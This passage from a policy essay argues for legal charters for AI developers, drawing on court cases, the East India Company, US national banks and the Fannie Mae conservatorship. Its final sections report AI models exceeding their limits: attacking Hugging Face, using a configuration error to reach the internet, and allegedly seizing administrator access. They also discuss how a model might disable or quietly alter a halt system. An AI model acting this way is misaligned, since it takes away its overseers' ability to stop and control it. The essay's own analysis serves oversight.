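The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case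 Next?*).

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, makes a serious argument for the department's side. It says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army cannot plan an operation around software that may stop working partway through. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. It does not explain why the February order required contractors to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

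This is only one case, and it concerned how the military could use a model, not whether the model was safe to release. The same government also restricted how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models that June. The state therefore wanted looser limits on its own use and tighter limits on everyone else's. That suggests a desire for control more than a general dislike of limits, but a safety duty would still need protection from that desire.

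A charter could help because the department asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, which the department could demand to renegotiate. If a statute had forbidden the developer to supply its models for certain purposes, the company could not have agreed to drop the limit, and officials would have had to persuade Congress to remove it. The statute should state that obeying the safety duty is never grounds for calling a company a supply-chain risk. Otherwise, on the majority's reading, a developer might face exclusion for doing what its charter required.

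### When a hybrid becomes part of the government

Because Anthropic is a private company, it could argue that the government had punished it for its speech. A hybrid corporation might not be able to make that argument. Two Supreme Court cases about Amtrak, the passenger railroad Congress created in 1970, are useful guides to when a hybrid counts as part of the government.

In *Lebron* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to show his political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The court disregarded the statute's description of Amtrak as private. It held that a corporation is part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights if the government creates it by special law to further governmental aims and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

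*Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned a law that told Amtrak to help write performance standards affecting the freight railroads whose tracks it used. The freight companies objected that Congress could not give regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was not private for this purpose, because the government owned most of its stock, chose most of its board, set its goals and supervised it closely. In 2016, the appeals court in Washington held that the arrangement was still unfair, because it let a self-interested company regulate its competitors. In 2018, the same court removed an arbitration clause that could have let an arbitrator overrule the government's regulator, and accepted the rest of the arrangement.

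Under the 1995 test, COMSAT would have counted as private, because the president appointed only three of its 15 directors. A company in which the state held only a special share and one board seat would also count as private. A developer with a congressional charter and a permanent majority of government directors would probably count as part of the government. The 50% stake Sanders proposed is harder to classify. It would apply to companies that Congress did not create, but the 2015 decision looked more broadly at ownership and control.

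Counting as part of the government would have large consequences for a company whose product produces speech. If the company trained its model to refuse certain political topics, users could sue over censorship. If it searched their conversations for evidence of crimes, it might need a warrant. These limits would protect the public but could slow some safety measures, such as banning a user who seems to be planning an attack. And if the company refused a military request, it could hardly claim a constitutional right to free speech against the government it belonged to. A charter that relies on directors who can refuse the state's requests should therefore keep government appointees in the minority.

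### Keeping the roles apart

The OECD advises governments to separate their roles as owner and regulator of a company. The Treasury or a public fund could hold shares in AI developers while a different agency tested the models and decided whether to halt them. This would keep officials who watch the share price out of safety decisions, but both bodies would still answer to a president, and a president who calls into Nvidia's board meeting could also call the regulator. Congress could try to protect the regulator's director from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, so requiring written reasons and court review may be more reliable.

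Officials cannot use non-voting shares to steer a company, but they still have a financial interest in its growth. An equal stake in every developer would weaken their interest in the growth of any one. Suppose halting one developer costs its shareholders $100 billion, and $80 billion of that moves to its rivals as customers switch. A fund with 5% of that developer alone would lose $5 billion, while a fund with 5% of every developer would lose $1 billion. Altman's reported idea of taking 5% of all the leading companies has this advantage over a stake in OpenAI alone. It would not reduce the government's financial incentive to avoid a rule that slowed the whole industry.

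The armed forces need a different remedy, since a halt on a new model would deprive them of a tool rather than money. They could use models from several suppliers and keep an approved older version of each. A halt would then disrupt their work less, and they would have less reason to lobby against it.

The charter should also require the state to put its instructions to the company in writing and publish them, except for secret instructions, which should go to a committee of Congress. Britain tried something similar after 1945, when it gave ministers power to issue formal directions to nationalised industries. Ministers seldom used the power and relied instead on private pressure, which carried less political risk. An AI charter could discourage this by letting the company ignore any unpublished request to weaken a safety measure, and by making it unlawful for officials to punish the company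 for doing so.

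## Renewing, revoking and taking over a charter

Rules against secret pressure protect a company that keeps its safety duty. If a company breaks that duty, the legislature can, as a last resort, let its charter expire, revoke it early, rewrite its terms, or leave it in place and put someone else in charge of the company. These sanctions can cost the owners far more than a fine, but the public can also lose whatever the company was providing. If a company expects officials to hold back for that reason, the sanctions will do little to deter it.

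An end date makes the threat stronger, because a company with a fixed term loses its privileges unless it persuades the legislature to renew them. If the charter runs indefinitely, the company only needs the legislature to do nothing, which is usually easier.

### The East India Company's renewals

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2016) recounts that during the company's first century and a half, kings and parliaments licensed rival traders and made the company lend them money to keep its monopoly. *There can be no Partnership with the King* (Bogart, 2015) argues that this instability held back the company's performance. A state that can renegotiate a charter whenever it likes may therefore discourage long-term investment, which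 for an AI developer would include safety research.

After a military victory in 1757, the company took control of Bengal, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect the province's taxes. A parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in presents that Bengal's rulers had given to the company's men and other Britons in those years. Famine struck in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the company, estimated in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and reported that the company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. (Many historians think his death toll too high.)

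Later in 1772 the company ran short of cash. It had borrowed heavily, paid large dividends and filled its warehouses with unsold tea. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions.

| Date | What Parliament gained | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Limits on dividends, copies of letters about Indian government, a governor-general and council named by law | Its trade monopoly and the government of Bengal |
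| 1784 | A Board of Control that could rewrite the company's orders on government, war and taxes | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Trade with India for other British merchants | The China trade, the tea trade and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | An end to all the company's trade | The government of India, and a dividend paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Direct rule by the Crown, and the company's armed forces | Its shares and the dividend |
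| 1874 | The end of the company | Nothing, though its shareholders received £200 for each £100 of stock |

Parliament got its main powers to supervise the East India Company in 1773 and 1784, when the company's charter was not about to expire. In 1773 its leverage came from the company's need for money, and in 1784 from the government's recent election win after a long fight over India. From 1793 Parliament renewed the company's privileges for 20 years at a time. The approaching deadlines gave the company's opponents a date to work towards and led to long parliamentary inquiries, which gave them evidence.

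But a deadline did not give those opponents a majority. Bogart attributes the end of the Indian monopoly in 1813 to the falling value of the company's customs payments, the growing influence of manufacturers outside London, and the assassination of the prime minister, which weakened the company's political connections. Other merchants were also ready to take over the trade, but nobody was as ready to govern India, and Parliament left that to the company. The last renewal, in 1853, set no end date, and the company continued to govern until a rebellion in 1857 discredited it.

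The worst plunder by the East India Company's own men came before 1773, when Parliament had almost no control over the company. But later supervision did much less to restrain policies that also benefited the British state. The 1784 act called schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", yet the company went on to conquer much of India, often with ministers' support. It also sold opium at auctions in Calcutta to traders who smuggled it into China, and the tax revenue gave its supervisors a reason to tolerate this. An AI supervisor would be similarly tempted to tolerate a developer's dangerous work if it was also useful to the government.

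Under the 1833 settlement, the East India Company's shareholders received 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, for 40 years, and then £12 million for their shares. This generous compensation made it easier to end the company's trade, but it also meant that losing the charter was hardly a punishment. A charter for an AI developer could allow compensation when the state revokes it because of a change in policy, and rule out compensation when the developer has seriously breached its safety duty.

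A government can also use a renewal to raise money. The Bank of England's charter of 1694 guaranteed it 11 years, after which Parliament could dissolve it on a year's notice. Broz and Grossman (2004), in *Paying for privilege*, found that Parliament started renegotiating the charter when the Crown needed money. The charter came up for renegotiation nine times by 1844, and Parliament renewed it each time. Broz (2001), in *Paying for the Privilege of Bank of England Charters, 1694-1843*, adds that the government would have had to repay its loan to dissolve the bank. A government short of money could hardly make a convincing threat to do so.

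By analogy, officials renewing an AI charter might ask for cheaper military models and overlook missed safety tests. This would be harder if the supervisor had to publish its safety findings several months before each renewal. A twenty-year term would also be far too long for a technology that changes every few months. Five years might be reasonable, provided the state could suspend particular privileges between renewals.

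### How the Second Bank ended

The Second Bank of the United States had a 20-year charter that expired in March 1836. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied to renew it in January 1832. His allies in Congress expected that President Andrew Jackson would not dare to veto the renewal before that autumn's election. The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85, but Jackson vetoed it in July. Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him, and he won the election.

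Because the bank's charter was expiring, Jackson could end it by vetoing its renewal. If the charter had been permanent, he would have needed Congress to pass a law against the bank. A fixed term therefore gives a great deal of power to a hostile president, who could use it against a company for its politics as easily as for its safety record.

Jackson acted against the Second Bank before its charter expired in 1836. The charter let the Treasury secretary stop depositing federal money in the bank, as long as he gave Congress his reasons. When Secretary William Duane refused to do this in 1833, Jackson replaced him with Roger Taney. From that October, Taney sent new revenue to selected state banks, while the government spent its remaining balance at the Second Bank. This sanction did not need a vote, and it began within days of Taney's appointment.

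Biddle cut the bank's lending sharply that winter, and businesses ran short of credit. The bank had to lend less as its deposits shrank, but he also wrote privately that only evidence of suffering would move Congress. A company can try to make ending its charter more harmful to the public in this way. An AI developer could threaten to cut off hospitals or power companies that used its models, so its charter should require it to maintain essential services during a dispute.

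Historians disagree about how much damage the end of the bank did. Prices rose quickly in the mid-1830s, banks stopped paying out gold and silver in a panic in 1837, and a long depression began in 1839. Bray Hammond, writing in 1957, blamed Jackson for removing the institution that had restrained reckless state banks. In 1969 the economist Peter Temin replied that state banks had not run down their reserves. He attributed the rise in prices mainly to silver from abroad, and the later crisis to British credit and cotton prices. In 2002 Peter Rousseau put some of the blame back on Jackson's government, because its rules on land sales and transfers of federal money drained the New York banks just before the panic.

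If Temin is right, the country could do without the bank more easily than Biddle claimed. Even on Rousseau's account, much of the harm came from how the government managed its money afterwards, which suggests that governments should plan the transition before a charter expires. After its federal charter expired in 1836, the bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter, speculated in cotton and failed in 1841. An AI developer that lost a federal charter could similarly reincorporate in Delaware and carry on with fewer duties, unless a separate law still applied to its models.

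### What the courts allow

An American charter can be hard to change after the state has granted it. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn Dartmouth College, which had a royal charter from 1769, into a state university. The legislature enlarged the college's board of trustees and put overseers above it. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution barred the state from impairing it.

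Justice Joseph Story suggested that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it, which would make that power part of the contract. States soon did this in individual charters, general laws and their constitutions.

The Constitution's contracts clause binds only the states, but Congress still cannot take property without due process. The Supreme Court applied both points in the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879). Congress had helped finance the Union Pacific railroad and had reserved the right to amend its charter. In 1878 it ordered the company to set aside part of its earnings each year to repay its debts, and the court upheld the order. The ruling would be a helpful precedent for a legislature that wanted to add a safety reserve or a stricter testing duty to a charter after investors had bought their shares.

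Repealing a charter takes away a company's privileges under it but not its property. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, in the early 1880s, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a street railway's charter under a reserved power. But it noted that the company's property and contracts survived the repeal, and that the courts would protect the rights of shareholders and creditors. An AI developer's model weights would presumably count as property, so the developer would keep them after a repeal. If the state wants custody of the weights after a breach, the charter needs to provide for that from the start.

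A promise to leave the company alone could also be expensive to break. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. If Congress promised not to nationalise AGI Corp, as Bostrom proposes, it might still be able to break that promise, but the government could owe very large damages.

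The state can reduce a charter's value without changing its text by helping a competitor. A Massachusetts company collected tolls on a bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 the legislature chartered a second bridge close by, which later became free to cross, and the first company lost nearly all its traffic. The Supreme Court held in *Charles River Bridge* (1837) that the company had no monopoly because its charter did not expressly grant one. A threat to help a competitor is more credible than a threat to close a company, because the public gains a supplier. For AI, though, helping a competitor would be a poor response to carelessness caused by a race between developers.

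### Taking over the company

Conservatorship lets the state punish the owners without closing the business. When the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, it acquired the powers of their directors and shareholders and replaced both chief executives. The companies were still buying mortgages the following week. Their charters stayed in force and their shares remained outstanding.

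In return for its support, the Treasury received preferred shares that paid 10% a year on what it had put in. In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced that fixed payment with a payment of nearly all the companies' profits. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion, when they would have paid about $19 billion under the old terms.

Shareholders sued, and most of their case failed in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Congress had forbidden courts to restrain the agency when it acted within its powers as conservator. The Supreme Court read those powers broadly, holding that the agency could act in the public's interest even if that was not best for the companies. The same decision let the president dismiss the agency's director at will. Shareholders did better with a contract claim in a lower court, where a jury awarded them about $612 million in August 2023, a small fraction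 of what the sweep had brought in.

Under *Collins*, a conservator could put the public first by making an AI developer delay a profitable launch, without having to show that the delay was good for shareholders. But the same freedom would let the conservator speed up development if the president wanted it. In January 2026, President Trump ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to bring down mortgage rates. Slodysko (2026) reports that the FHFA then quietly allowed them to buy nearly twice as much, which could expose them to new risks. If Congress wanted a conservator to make an AI developer safer, it would have to write that aim into the law and give the courts some power to enforce it.

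### Why the state has not let go

The conservatorship of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae has been much harder to end than to start. Layton (2022) argues in *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?* that a handful of policy decisions under four presidents together extended it far beyond what anyone had expected. By December 2026 it had lasted more than 18 years.

Part of the difficulty is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still have too little capital, even though they have kept their profits since 2019. Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the future of housing finance* puts their combined net worth at $179 billion in early 2026, against a capital requirement of $328 billion. The Treasury would also have to decide what to do with its $400 billion claim, which ranks ahead of the ordinary shareholders. New investors would have little reason to buy if the Treasury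 insisted on the full sum, but giving up the claim would hand a large gain to people who bought the old shares cheaply.

The other difficulty is that the mortgage market depends on the two companies. They support about 70% of American home loans, according to GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), and critics fear that releasing them could unsettle markets and raise mortgage rates.

The Trump administration has repeatedly raised expectations of a sale of shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fortune's *Privatizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the wrong way* (2025) reported that a sale could come by the second quarter of 2026. Officials also told reporters that the companies were ready to sell between 2.5% and 5% of their shares if Trump agreed (National Mortgage News, *GSE 'IPO' ready for 2.5-5% initial sale if Trump OKs*). That sale would not by itself have ended the conservatorship.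 On October 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November the effort had collapsed (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*).

An AI developer could easily get stuck in conservatorship, because a government that collects its profits and directs its models would have little reason to release it. Congress could limit the takeover to two years and require a vote to extend it. When the takeover ended, the conservator would sell the company to new owners under the same safety duty. The old owners should not automatically get the company back, because then they could just wait out the takeover.

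### Sanctions the state can afford

If the government's cyber defence depends on one developer's models, closing that developer could do more immediate harm than the charter breach officials want to punish, and its directors would know this. *The Invisible Charter* makes a related argument about countries that rely on foreign AI, comparing the leading developers to the East India Company, which moved from trade to government as others came to depend on it. The comparison is loose, since no AI developer has an army or collects taxes. But one of the paper's remedies, guaranteeing that users can move to another supplier, would make a threat to close any single developer more believable.

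Officials will sometimes accept a lot of disruption to cut off a supplier. The Department of Defense ordered its contractors to drop Anthropic's Claude during a war, even though Claude was already in use. But the department was angry and had other suppliers, so it might not respond the same way to a safety breach by a developer that was cooperating with it.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in 1992 that regulators should have a range of penalties and use the mild ones first. A regulator that can only close a company will usually do nothing. In the earlier example, a developer gained $20 billion by skipping a safety measure. Inspectors noticed the omission half the time, and the state then revoked the $400 billion charter one time in ten, so the expected loss was also $20 billion. If the state instead responded nine times in ten with a suspension that cost the developer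 $50 billion, the expected loss would be $22.5 billion, enough to make the safety measure worthwhile.

| Sanction | What it stops | What can continue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended training | Further work on new models | Service to customers | Officials must know about every large training run |
| Halted release | A launch | Training and internal use | The model can still escape or do harm inside the company |
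| Replaced managers | Decisions by those who broke the duty | The whole business | Key staff may leave too |
| Custody of model weights | The company's sole control of its models | Service, if the custodian can run it | Another copy is another target for thieves |

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a frontier developer can suspend training without closing. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

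OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time the pause included evaluations of the company's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the safeguards added since the July attack, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them. Models must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to meet its safety standards.

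OpenAI has a central halt system for emergencies. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers the company's research infrastructure and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down.

Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but that time is counted only from when someone decides to stop. During the September incident, a monitor raised an alarm within minutes and an employee acknowledged it, but an automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A reliable halt system would have saved most of that time, but it would have helped much less in July, when OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

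The halt system also has to be out of the models' reach. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Stopping all output when the halt system fails is a sensible precaution against a model that disables it, but it would be harder to guard against a model that altered the system but left it apparently working.

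OpenAI, not the state, holds the power to halt a release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a group of internal leaders recommend safeguards, which management accepts or rejects, and the board's safety committee oversees these decisions. Under the agreement with California and Delaware, that committee can halt a release. California had to go to court, and it did not sue until four months after the Hugging Face attack.

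A charter could require the developer to use its own system to carry out a supervisor's halt order within minutes. Engineers should also be able to order a halt, because they may see the danger first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start. It also proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress over decisions such as training new models.

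Power over the restart may matter even more. OpenAI alone decided when to end each pause, and commercial pressure to resume grows each day a training run is paused. In September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It said it was still working towards fully rigorous safety cases. A charter could make the principle binding by forbidding a restart after a serious incident until the supervisor had accepted the developer's written case. The supervisor would need a deadline, and the developer a right to appeal to a court if the supervisor missed it, so that inaction did not turn a short suspension into a closure.

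### Replacing managers and holding the weights

If a developer ignored a halt order or kept breaking its duty, the supervisor could remove the managers responsible. This worked smoothly at Fannie Mae, but mortgage staff had few comparable employers to go to in the autumn of 2008. AI researchers have many such employers, and OpenAI's employees reversed Sam Altman's dismissal within days by threatening to leave. A charter could make departures less likely by delaying part of employees' share awards until a conservatorship ends. Removing only the few people who broke the duty and appointing a successor whom the researchers respect would also help.

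An independent custodian could keep an encrypted copy of each frontier model's weights and release it only to a court-approved conservator. This would preserve the weights for the state even if many of the staff left. The copy would let someone else maintain essential services and prevent the managers from threatening to delete the only version. Custody would not stop the company from running its own copies, so the supervisor would still need the power to halt them.

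Weights are also useless without computers to run them on. Developers rent much of their computing power, and a supplier's contract could let it withdraw when the state takes over. The 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lets a conservator enforce most contracts even if they contain a clause ending them on a takeover. An AI charter would need the same provision for data centres and cloud services, or a supplier that owned shares in the developer could shut down the conservator's models on the first day.
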